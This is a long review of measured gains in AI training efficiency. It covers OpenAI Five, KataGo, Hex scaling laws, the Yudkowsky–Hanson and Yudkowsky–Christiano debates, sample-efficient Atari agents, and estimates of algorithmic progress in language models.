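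*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that training OpenAI Five took 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. The team then trained a second player, Rerun, from scratch with 150 petaflop/s-days, a roughly 5-fold reduction in compute. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the finished OpenAI Five, so the reduction at equal strength must have been somewhat larger.

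Rerun learned to play from scratch, but it started with the final network design, training settings, game version, and code connecting the program to the game. The first run had none of these at the start. It lasted ten months, during which Dota's publisher kept changing the rules and OpenAI's researchers kept changing the network. The researchers used a set of techniques they called surgery to carry the trained parameters across more than twenty such changes. By their own naive estimate, restarting after every major change would have stretched the project to 40 months.

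So part of the 5-fold saving in compute came from not having to build the system while training it. Hernandez and Brown add that some of the first run's compute went into adapting to new versions of the game, though they find the amount hard to quantify. Berner and colleagues report that the first run levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached, so the repeated surgery seems to have done some lasting harm. They also say that nobody could have trained Rerun without the lessons of the first run.

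Self-play in Dota was also less pure than in Go. The program played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. Its reward also depended on events such as gathering resources or losing a character, because a win or loss after 20,000 decisions was too sparse a signal. Team members who knew the game well designed these rewards, which Berner and colleagues say were important to success.

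OpenAI estimates that the program needed about 45,000 years of play. In small experiments on early training, using each piece of game data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning. A method that needs this much new experience only works where a computer can generate it cheaply. Later systems such as EfficientZero were designed to learn from less.

### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

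KataGo gives by far the best evidence of the three, because its developer tried to measure what produced the reduction in compute. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. ELF trained on 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks, or 74 chip-years. KataGo passed its strength after 19 days on about 27 chips of the same type, or 1.4 chip-years, so ELF used 53 times as many chip-years.

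Wu checked this with a second measure, which estimates the computation for each position from the size of the network and so removes most differences in hardware and engineering. It also gave a factor of about 50. In matches, KataGo beat ELF by 69 to 96 Elo points, both with equal numbers of playouts and with equal time.

Wu measured each technique's contribution by removing one at a time in shorter training runs of about two days. The table shows how many times as long training took to reach the same rating without each technique.

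| Technique | Applies to | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing deep and shallow searches | self-play generally | 1.37 |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the bad ones from the training targets | self-play generally | 1.25 |
| Giving every part of the network a summary of the whole board | self-play generally | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's next move as well | self-play generally | 1.30 |
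| Predicting the final score and who will own each point on the board | Go | 1.65 |
| Feeding in Go concepts, and shortening the end of the game | Go | 1.55 |

The general techniques give a combined 3.6-fold saving, and the Go-specific ones give 2.6-fold. Together they account for a factor of 9.1, which leaves a factor of 5.5 of the 50-fold saving unexplained. The 50-fold saving equals 5.6 doublings in efficiency, of which general techniques account for 1.8, Go-specific ones for 1.4, and unknown causes for 2.5.

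Wu thinks the 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended, and attributes some of the remainder to infrastructure and implementation. Two other differences probably matter. KataGo started with a small network, which needed about 1/24 as much compute per position as its final one, and enlarged it in steps. It also averaged between 225 and 400 playouts per move, while ELF used 1,600. None of the short runs tested the gradual enlargement or used as many playouts as ELF.

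The first technique in the table reduces waste by varying how deeply KataGo searches each move. Many quick games help train the value output, which gets only one result per game, while slow, deep searches help train the move probabilities, which are trained on the searches themselves. AlphaZero used the same search depth for every move. KataGo searched deeply on a quarter of its moves, trained only on those, and played the rest quickly to finish the game.

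The largest single reduction in training compute, a factor of 1.65, came from a more detailed score, which trained the network to predict who owns each point on the board. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the loss alone doesn't show where the mistake was. A prediction of who owns each point can be wrong in exactly that corner, and training can correct it there. Wu classes this method as specific to Go but suggests a more general one, which is to train networks to predict the smaller outcomes that make up a larger one. The score at the end of every game was already perfectly accurate, so the gain came from the added detail.

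It is unclear how well the general techniques transfer between games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) uses several ideas from KataGo but warns that their value depends on the game, since the same compute may be best spent on finishing more long games in Go but on searching more positions in chess.

The factor of 50 also depends on which program KataGo is compared with. KataGo used only about 10 times less compute than Leela Zero, a volunteer project that trained over several years. The gap may be smaller partly because Leela Zero also enlarged its network gradually. Wu calls the compute estimate for Leela Zero highly approximate, and the comparison leaves out the help Leela Zero got from ELF's games. Still, part of the 50-fold reduction probably reflects ELF's heavy use of compute.

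KataGo's developers used more compute even though training a strong player now needed less. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the latest networks at that time had trained for over 15,000 chip-days, about 30 times as long as the original run, and were stronger.

### What the doubling times imply if they continue

The 8-fold saving in compute for Go over one year means training efficiency doubled every 4 months. The 5-fold saving for Dota over two months means it doubled about every 25 days, the figure Hernandez and Brown give. Over five years, the image-recognition rate of one doubling every 16 months would multiply efficiency by about 13, the Go rate by 33,000, and the Dota rate, with 73 doublings, by 9 × 10²¹. Training a player as good as OpenAI Five would then take seven operations, far fewer than OpenAI Five's 159-million-parameter network needs to choose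 a single action.

Hernandez and Brown warn that both figures belong to a different regime from image recognition and translation. The periods are short, and the gains come mostly from one research group instead of a large scientific community. A group that has just shown that something is possible usually knows of many things it did badly. Berner and colleagues admit that they settled many details of OpenAI Five, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests. Fixing these produces a large one-time reduction in training compute.

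The length of the period is also partly arbitrary. Berner and colleagues date Rerun's training from 18 May to 12 June 2019 but say it took two months, while OpenAI's summary of the efficiency study puts Rerun three months after the original. Three months would make the doubling time 39 days. But the researchers began learning the lessons that reduced Rerun's compute when the first run started in June 2018. Counted from then, the 5-fold gain took nearly a year, a doubling about every five months.

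Hernandez and Brown did think the game results carried some information about longer trends. They calculated that Go would need only another 3-fold gain over five years, and Dota another 5-fold gain, to outpace image recognition. This is a much more modest use of the numbers than extrapolating them, and it works because a large early gain still counts toward the total even if progress then slows. The Go calculation, however, relies on the doubtful factor of 8.

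### Predicting performance in Hex

The savings above compare one method with another, but a forecaster also needs to know how much a single method gains from more compute, and whether small experiments can predict that gain. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied this with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so researchers can vary the difficulty by changing the board size.

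Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the networks' size and how long they trained. He saved 2,800 snapshots and had them play each other to obtain Elo ratings. Training took about 500 GPU-hours in total. He then found the best rating for each board at each level of training compute.

On every board, the ratings stay flat while the networks play almost randomly, rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, and flatten again at perfect play, which Jones set at zero. The rising part fits

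Elo = 510 log₁₀ *C* − 430*n* − 4,400,

where *C* is training compute in FLOP and *n* is the length of the board's side. Ten times the compute adds about 500 points. One more row costs 430 points, and recovering them takes 10^(430/510), or 7 times, the compute. Perfect play on a 9×9 board takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by this formula.

When Jones fitted the curve to small boards only, it predicted the results on larger ones well, and the error shrank exponentially as he added boards. Ordinary scaling laws predict how a bigger model will do on the same problem, whereas his predict how it will do on a harder one, which is closer to what forecasters of general AI need. Jones had a big advantage, however, because board size measures difficulty exactly, and nobody has a similar measure for tasks ranging from writing a short program to running a research project.

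Doubling compute in Hex adds about 150 rating points, so the player with twice the compute wins roughly two games in three. Jones points out that a simple lottery gives the same odds. If each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws wins exactly two thirds of the time. He says the match may be a coincidence. The gain from a doubling differs between games. In KataGo's short runs, the lost points and the extra training time imply 165 to 260 points per doubling, so a forecaster can't use one game's rate to convert ratings into compute in another.

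Jones also measured the tradeoff between compute used in training and compute used during play. On the 9×9 board, a player with 10 times the training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, it could examine 30 positions per move where the less trained player needed 450. The tradeoff ends when the search is down to a single position.

He had expected that improving a player would take much less extra compute during play than during training, since compute during play only has to improve one move, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. Longer training can still use less compute overall if the player will play many games, because training happens only once. Others have since applied the rate at which one kind of compute can replace the other to language models. Because search can substitute for training, unequal search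 would have distorted Wu's comparison of training compute, but both sides had 1,600 playouts in the main test.

Jones's laws describe one algorithm playing one game, Hex, and don't measure how fast algorithms improve. Jones notes that the laws' smoothness might come from the game's unusually simple rules.

### The 2017 dispute over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived an argument about general AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson began in 2008. They disagreed about whether one AI system could improve itself so fast that it far surpassed all others, which Yudkowsky called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes his definition of it as a jump in capability that is fast (weeks or hours) and local (confined to one system).

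Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero fitted his view much better than Hanson's. As he understood it, Hanson expected strong AI to need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, built by many companies. AlphaGo Zero was one network from one laboratory, and it played better because it did not use what people had learned about Go over centuries. Go programs had also gone from hopeless against professionals to far better than them in about two years, without any AI improving itself. If a simpler design alone could produce such jumps, he saw little reason to expect general AI to arrive slowly and from many developers.

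He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can play itself. He replied that people had access to the same system and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days.

Yudkowsky's argument understates how much computation AlphaGo Zero needed. The 4 TPUs he mentions are what it played on, and training took vastly more. OpenAI placed AlphaGo Zero at the top of its 300,000-fold rise in training compute since AlexNet. The three days of training are also less impressive given how many games they included. A commenter on his post estimated that a serious player who plays two games a day for 60 years gets through about 44,000, and AlphaGo Zero played over 100 times as many. It could only practise fast enough to learn that quickly because the game and its scoring ran inside a computer.

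Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple tools with superhuman performance on particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. In his experience, most real problems needed complicated combinations of such tools, and the hard part was managing that complexity. He saw one more simple tool as weak evidence that a final one would soon make the complexity unnecessary. He also thought the relevant comparison was with the abilities of a whole economy, and that it was not unusual for a small team to make a big advance in one narrow product. Before changing his mind, he wanted to see a dataset of software projects showing that some kind of AI research produced broader and more sudden gains than other software.

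Hanson was right that success in one game can't settle how broad systems will develop, but his count of tools undervalues how widely the new one applied. Within two months, AlphaZero had used nearly the same method, with almost no adjustment between games, to beat the best chess and shogi programs, which had depended on decades of specialised work. Even so, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each game had exact rules and results.

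Language models provided evidence for both sides. In a 2020 comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard design with a lot of compute had beaten many specialised systems, then improved substantially just by getting bigger. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else's models. Yudkowsky has since said that events had supported his side of the debate more than Hanson's.

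Some of Hanson's specific predictions did badly. He expected machines to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before they could learn from ordinary writing. He also thought the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains, but Scott Alexander observes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Alexander writes that Paul Christiano, who proposed the chess-engine matches, has taken over as the main defender of gradual progress.

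Hanson's broader emphasis on resources and accumulated knowledge has held up better. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that compute mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected, and that even on the estimates most favorable to him, algorithms account for only about half of progress. In 2017, another commenter objected that people get most of their knowledge from other people and that any general AI would too, whereas a Go program can work everything out from the board. Like AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 had a simple design and a large budget, but it learned from text that people had written.

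## Learning from less data, in video games and in language

When experience is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect, data efficiency limits what a system can learn, however much compute its developers have. A self-play program can keep generating new games, but a robot learning to fold laundry has to wait for the cloth to fall, and a hospital can't try a treatment a million times.

Developers can use more compute to reduce the data a system needs, so data efficiency should be measured separately. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) averaged five networks in an agent that plays Atari games, old console games that researchers use as a standard test. Given the same amount of play, the five networks together scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is human performance, while a single network scored 0.84. Training the five took about eight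 times as much compute. This is progress for a developer who is short of data, but one with a fast simulator would probably do better to let a single network play for longer.

### Doubling times from published curves

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) applies Hernandez and Brown's approach to training samples, such as frames of a game, instead of compute. For a given task and score, sample efficiency is 1/*S*, where *S* is the number of samples a program needs to reach that score.

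Reinforcement-learning results are hard to reproduce, so Dorner used published results instead of rerunning programs. Papers usually include a training curve, which plots score against experience, and Dorner read off where each curve first reached the target. For each paper's date, Dorner took the lowest *S* published by then and fitted an exponential to these values. A paper that set no record still added a point, so long periods without improvement lowered the estimated rate of improvement.

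| Task | Target | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | median score of DQN | 11 months |
| 57 Atari games | median score of Double DQN | 10 months |
| 57 Atari games | median score of Dueling DQN | 15 months |
| 57 Atari games | median score of C51 | 18 months |
| Simulated bodies, from exact positions | various | 11 months on average (5 to 24) |
| Simulated bodies, from images | various | 5 months on average (4 to 9) |

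The four Atari targets come from DQN and three of its successors. In the last two rows, a program controls a simulated body, such as a walking figure. Some versions of the task give the program the exact position and speed of every body part, while others give it only an image, from which it has to work out the positions and speeds.

Most of these rates are faster than the 16-month doubling in compute efficiency for image recognition, but they are unreliable. The five-month estimate is the weakest because the test behind it had existed only since 2018, and many of the researchers who used it were explicitly aiming for sample efficiency, unlike most of the early Atari researchers. If that rate continued, a simulated figure would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which Dorner considers almost certainly impossible. The Atari estimates cover a longer period, but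 the record for the full set of games had not improved since 2018, and the 18-month estimate is based on a record that changed once in three years.

Meanwhile, the most ambitious Atari projects increased their frames per game 450-fold in about five years, from 200 million (39 days of continuous play) to 90 billion (nearly 48 years). The best median score doubled every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, and every 23 months when they kept to 200 million. Dorner takes this to mean that roughly half of the progress on Atari came from training on more frames, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute.

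### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k, a test that Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019 with a program called SimPLe, takes away the option of playing longer. A program gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games and learns every game from scratch. Each action lasts four frames, so at 60 frames a second this is 111 minutes of play, about as much practice as the human tester had. Researchers report a human-normalized score,

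(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

which is 0 for random button-pressing and 1 for the tester's level.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) described EfficientZero, the first program to beat the tester on both the mean and the median score across the 26 games. EfficientZero builds on DeepMind's MuZero, which extends AlphaZero's search to games whose rules it isn't given by learning a substitute for them. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers (the state), and another takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. The search tries out sequences of actions inside this learned model before the program presses a button.

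With only two hours of play, MuZero's median score was 0.23. Its model learned only from rewards and from its own estimates of values and good moves, which provide few numbers per step and are often noisy. Ye and colleagues changed three things:

- **Matching the next state.** The predicted next state has to agree with the state that the first network computes from the actual next screen. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, where a reward gives it one.
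- **Adding up rewards.** The model predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, anyone can see that a motionless paddle will miss the ball, but it is hard to predict the exact frame on which the point goes to the opponent.
- **Refreshing old experience.** Old games reflect the choices of a weaker player. The older the game, the fewer of its rewards the program uses to estimate values, and it fills in the rest with a new search in the learned model.

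They then removed each change in turn:

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| Without matching the next state | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Without adding up rewards | 1.48 | 0.55 |
| Without refreshing old experience | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Matching the next state helped most, for much the same reason that KataGo gained from predicting who owns each point on the board. The detailed information was already available, but the older program didn't train on it.

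DQN had reached a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 on the same games with 200 million frames, 500 times as many as EfficientZero used. If we treat the two systems as equally good, sample efficiency doubled about every nine months between early 2015 and late 2021, slightly faster than Dorner's Atari estimates. This estimate probably overstates the pace, because nobody had tuned DQN to learn quickly and it may have come close to its final score long before the last frame.

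The frame count also excludes the practice an agent does inside its learned model. Someone who learned the rules of chess in fifteen minutes and then spent years playing games in their head would need very little time at a real board, but we wouldn't usually say they had learned chess in fifteen minutes.

The averages hide large differences between games. EfficientZero beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games. In Breakout it scored 414 against the tester's 30.5, and that one game adds 0.55 to the mean. In Private Eye it scored 97 against almost 70,000. The 26 games also exclude those that need advanced exploration or memory, so human-level performance on them covers a narrower range of skills than it would on the full set.

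### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023, *Bigger, Better, Faster*, by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, showed that an agent could perform about as well as EfficientZero without planning. Its agent, BBF, does no search and picks the action with the highest estimated future reward. It needed at most a quarter of EfficientZero's running time, and training took around six hours per game on a single graphics chip.

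BBF combines a bigger network with heavier reuse of data. The standard Atari network had three convolutional layers, while BBF's has 15, each four times the usual width. DQN updates its network once every four actions, and BBF updates eight times per action, so it makes 32 times as many updates from the same amount of play. A large network updated this often on so little data tends to fit its early experience too closely. BBF therefore resets part of the network to random values at regular intervals and uses weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small. Its predecessor, SR-SPR, stopped improving at one to two times the usual width, so increasing size alone didn't help. With all the changes together, BBF reached human level with a fifth of the experience that SR-SPR needed.

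| Program | Year | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| SPR | 2020 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| Ensemble method of August 2026 | 2026 | 1.80 | 1.05 |

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports higher scores than the original with fewer simulated moves per decision. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed it as the best result on the test. The August 2026 entry comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), which reports a narrow win over BBF, 1.070 to 1.045, on the average of the middle half of scores. That average reduces the influence of games like Breakout. The comparison leaves out EfficientZero V2, whose median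 is clearly higher.

The best median rose more than sevenfold in the two years to 2021, and by only 18% after that. We can't calculate a doubling time from the table, because we don't know how much less data the newer programs would need to match the older scores. But the very fast gains on this test seem to be over, at least for programs that learn from scratch.

The agents that learn from the least data are inefficient in other ways. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compared EfficientZero V2 and BBF with an agent built for speed and found that the two need fewer frames but perform much worse per hour of training. Feigenbaum and colleagues found that making BBF's single network about five times larger took 14 times the compute and lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.72.

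### Yudkowsky and Christiano on EfficientZero

EfficientZero soon became part of the argument over whether AI progress is gradual. In a written conversation in November 2021, Yudkowsky told Paul Christiano that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". Christiano expected fairly smooth improvement, but Yudkowsky saw a large jump in one of the lines of research he considered closest to general AI, on a method that DeepMind had put real effort into.

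Both thought the number of frames was the right measure. Yudkowsky dismissed the ratio between scores as meaningless and wanted to know how many frames the previous best program would have needed to catch up. Nobody had run that experiment. The writer Gwern Branwen divided one program's score by the other's, assumed that scores rise roughly in proportion to experience, and guessed that MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames.

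Christiano found a factor of four believable and suspected that the truth was higher, but neither possibility changed his views much. He roughly guessed that the previous year had brought a factor of two and the year before that a factor of four, so another factor of four fit the pattern. The previous record on this test belonged to SPR, which came from a much smaller academic group, rather than to MuZero. SPR already learned to predict the next state but didn't plan, while MuZero planned but predicted less. Christiano thought that researchers would have expected a combination of the two to save data but use more compute, and that the difficulty of reimplementing MuZero had discouraged them from trying it.

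More broadly, Christiano expects steady progress where many people work on a problem and a lot of money depends on it. Few people worked on learning Atari in two hours, and he saw almost no economic value in it. Yudkowsky answered that the research leading to general AI might be just as neglected, and that progress there could then jump too. Christiano agreed that his view depends on that research not being neglected. He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021.

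The experiments by Ye and colleagues mostly support Christiano on the technical question. Ye and colleagues describe their next-state matching as quite similar to SPR's, and without it EfficientZero's median falls below SPR's. Much of the jump therefore came from combining two existing ideas. Yudkowsky can reply that combining them was fairly obvious, yet DeepMind, one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, hadn't published it. That is some evidence that capable people miss large gains. It is weaker evidence if DeepMind never cared about this test, and neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano knew whether it did.

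If Christiano is right that EfficientZero's gain was large because few people had tried, then fast progress on a game test partly reflects earlier neglect, and forecasters shouldn't expect the same rate in a crowded field.

### More updates, and weak comparisons

Some of the early progress came from changing a setting. In 2019, researchers made Rainbow, a 2017 descendant of DQN, more than ten times as sample-efficient when they tuned it for small amounts of data, mainly by updating the network more often for each sample. Dorner notes that such gains could make progress look faster than it is, since they need no new idea and have diminishing returns. One tuned version was also less compute-efficient, because it used a tenth of the samples but 32 times as much compute on each, or about three times as much compute overall.

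The saving is still useful to someone with a slow robot. But a forecaster who saw a tenfold gain in two years and expected another would be extrapolating from a setting that researchers had already raised. BBF raised it further and needed regular resets to compensate.

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that many papers also chose the wrong programs to compare themselves with. They assumed that the best method with plentiful data would be the best with little data as well. Korkmaz shows that the order can reverse, using a simplified setting in which a program estimates future reward from *d* features. Over *K* episodes of length *H*, the reward it loses while learning grows roughly as

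*H*(*d*√*K* + √*d* · *I* · *K*),

where *I* measures how badly the features describe the task even with unlimited data. The first term is the cost of learning many features from few episodes, and the second is the cost of having features that don't fit. Since √*K* grows more slowly than *K*, the first term matters more when there are few episodes and the second when there are many. A simple model with a small *d* can therefore win early and lose later to a richer model with a smaller *I*.

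Korkmaz then trained seven standard algorithms on Atari 100k. Dueling DQN, from 2016, had a median score of 0.230. Three more elaborate methods, C51, QRDQN and IQN, scored between 0.053 and 0.094, although methods like these lead when programs get 200 million frames. Earlier papers had mostly compared new methods with these more elaborate ones. For example, DrQ's reported improvement over a tuned version of Rainbow was 82%, but DrQ was only 11% better than plain Dueling DQN, which it was built on.

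The evidence is less one-sided than Korkmaz's wording suggests. Measured by the mean instead of the median, C51 and Double DQN are slightly ahead of Dueling DQN. BBF also shows that a much larger network can outperform smaller ones with little data if its designers keep it from overfitting, so capacity alone doesn't determine the ranking. The warning about baselines is better supported, and it matters for trends because a weak starting point makes later progress look faster. A rate measured with two hours of play also may not apply to systems that train on years of it, just as a saving measured at one strength of chess play doesn't hold at another.

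### The words a child hears

Language models learn from far more words than people do. A child hears about 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most about 84 million by age 12. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

The comparison understates the model's data efficiency a little, because a child also sees and touches things and gets answers to questions, and no child learns as many facts or languages as Llama 3. Still, the gap is so large that there may be a lot of room for improvement, which matters more as developers run short of new text.

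The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, gives researchers at most 100 million words of training text. Its tests cover grammar and basic language understanding, but not broad knowledge. In the first year, the winning entries scored higher on these tests than models trained on trillions of words, mainly because of a better network design. Many other entrants presented text in order of difficulty, but mostly gained little. In the second year, the organizers found that entries with more training compute tended to score much better, even though the word limit was the same for everyone.

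In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. Making the model bigger and repeating the text more often eventually caused overfitting. Weight decay 30 times stronger than usual fixed that, and averaging several independently trained models lowered the loss again. Together, these changes matched their baseline with 5.17 times less data. That estimate compares the limits that fitted curves approach as the size and number of models grow, so no single training run achieved it. But a model of more practical size, one eighth as large as the ensemble, kept 83% of the benefit of averaging when they trained it to imitate the ensemble.

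These are largely the methods that worked on Atari: more passes over the data, stronger weight decay, and averaging several networks. This is some of the better evidence that lessons about data efficiency carry over from games to language. However, it covers only pretraining, where the next token provides an exact target at every step. It also doesn't show how fast the methods improve, and none of these language results gives a yearly rate to compare with Dorner's.

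### Learning a new game after reading the internet

A pretrained model can also learn a new task quickly because it has already learned so much elsewhere. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people with eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on simple grid games with unknown rules. The 32 people learned the games while in a brain scanner. The models received each position as text, with objects identified only by colour, as they were for the people. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so they could learn about a game only from the record of their own moves and reasoning.

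The models needed about as many steps as people did to win a level for the first time, while EfficientZero V2 needed orders of magnitude more. The most successful model solved 65% of its levels and people solved 75%, but the conditions differed. People had 60 seconds per level, while the models had a step budget and some general hints about grid games. The models were worse at repeating a win. After their first win, people typically needed 32 steps to win the level again, EfficientZero V2 needed 40, and the models needed 45 to 88.

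Whether this makes the models data-efficient depends on whether we count the pretraining text. We have to count it when comparing the models with a child, and then they use far more data than the child does. But a developer applying an existing model to one new task has no reason to count it, and the data that developer needs has fallen by a larger factor than any tuning on Atari 100k has achieved.

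The advantage is much smaller in some other games. *Odysseus* (2026) trained a pretrained vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, on a game that requires more than 100 decisions in a row. The model needed roughly half as much experience as reinforcement learning from scratch. In *AtariBench* (2026), general models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 played Atari games in 30-second runs. Specialized agents, each trained on a single game, were available for 16 of the games and came first in 14.

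## How fast efficiency has improved in general-purpose models

The experiments on learning from less text gave no yearly rate of improvement. Estimates for training compute efficiency range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3 to 60. It warns that any legal threshold on training compute would have to come down as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. That compute would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years at 3-fold a year, or in about 20 months at 60-fold.

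Researchers rarely train large models with outdated methods for comparison, so most estimates come from records of existing models. These estimates require each model's release date, estimated training compute and some measure of capability. Some researchers then fit a formula in which performance depends on both scale and date, and use the date term to estimate the rate of progress. Others pick a score, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and fit a line through those models.

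### A scaling law with a time term

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the figure that later work usually starts from. They took an existing scaling law, in which a model's loss depends on its size and on how much text it trained on, and added the date:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^*α*) · e^(−*α*_year(*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B*/*D*^*β*) · e^(−*β*_year(*Y* − *Y*₀)).

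*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, *Y* is the date of publication and *Y*₀ is a reference year. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss from having a finite model, and *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss from having finite text. The two exponential factors represent algorithmic progress, which shrinks those extra losses every year even if model size and the amount of text stay the same. The constants *α*_year and *β*_year determine how fast they shrink.

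A lower loss at the same size is equivalent to a bigger model with the old methods. In this sense a model's effective size doubles every *T*_N = (*α*/*α*_year) ln 2 years, and its effective data every *T*_D = (*β*/*β*_year) ln 2 years. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so the two growth rates add up:

1/*T*_C = 1/*T*_N + 1/*T*_D.

If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, effective compute would double every 8.

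Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models and could use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. Each had a known size, amount of training text and date, and a loss on one of three standard test sets, two made from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared them by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. (The version they chose drops *E*, which their data couldn't pin down.)

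With that version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar middle value of 7.8 months but widens the interval to 1.5 to 17.6 months, so the choice of formula matters a lot.

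People usually round this historical baseline to 3-fold a year, but it is more uncertain than the original paper suggested. Anson Ho's 2026 guide for Epoch AI lists an interval of 1.5- to 64-fold for the same study, calculated with updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites 2- to 6-fold.

The uncertainty arises partly because the method doesn't observe algorithmic improvements directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for inputs. The time term captures all performance gains that didn't come from extra compute, including those from better training text. Compute also grew as methods improved over these years, which makes their effects hard to separate.

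Extending the trend over nine years implies that, by 2023, better methods would have been worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute since 2014, on top of roughly million-fold growth in compute itself. The 22,000 figure looks implausibly precise, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

### A line through the cheapest models

In the other method, which needs no scaling law, a researcher picks a score and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. On a graph of log compute against date, the slope of the line through these models gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed to reach that score falls.

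Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability fell for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over several widely used benchmarks, and took compute figures from Epoch AI's estimates. Scher then fitted a trend line for each of several score levels. A weighted average of the slopes gives a reduction of about 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold. Scher expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

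These scores include the effects of post-training, which Ho and colleagues deliberately left out in 2024, so the result should be higher than theirs. But each line passes through only a few models, and at an index score of 45, the line falls by an implausible 30,000-fold a year. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 don't account for most of the result, contrary to one objection. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16.

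Comparing two models released close together can give absurd rates of efficiency improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, efficiency would improve 5¹²-fold, or about 244-million-fold, in a year. The gap reflects how differently two companies used compute to train similar models, rather than a month of progress.

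Comparing models released further apart avoids this problem. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. To convert this gain in score into a compute saving, Ho's guide uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much compute the older approach would have needed to match the newer model's score. The resulting estimate is an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

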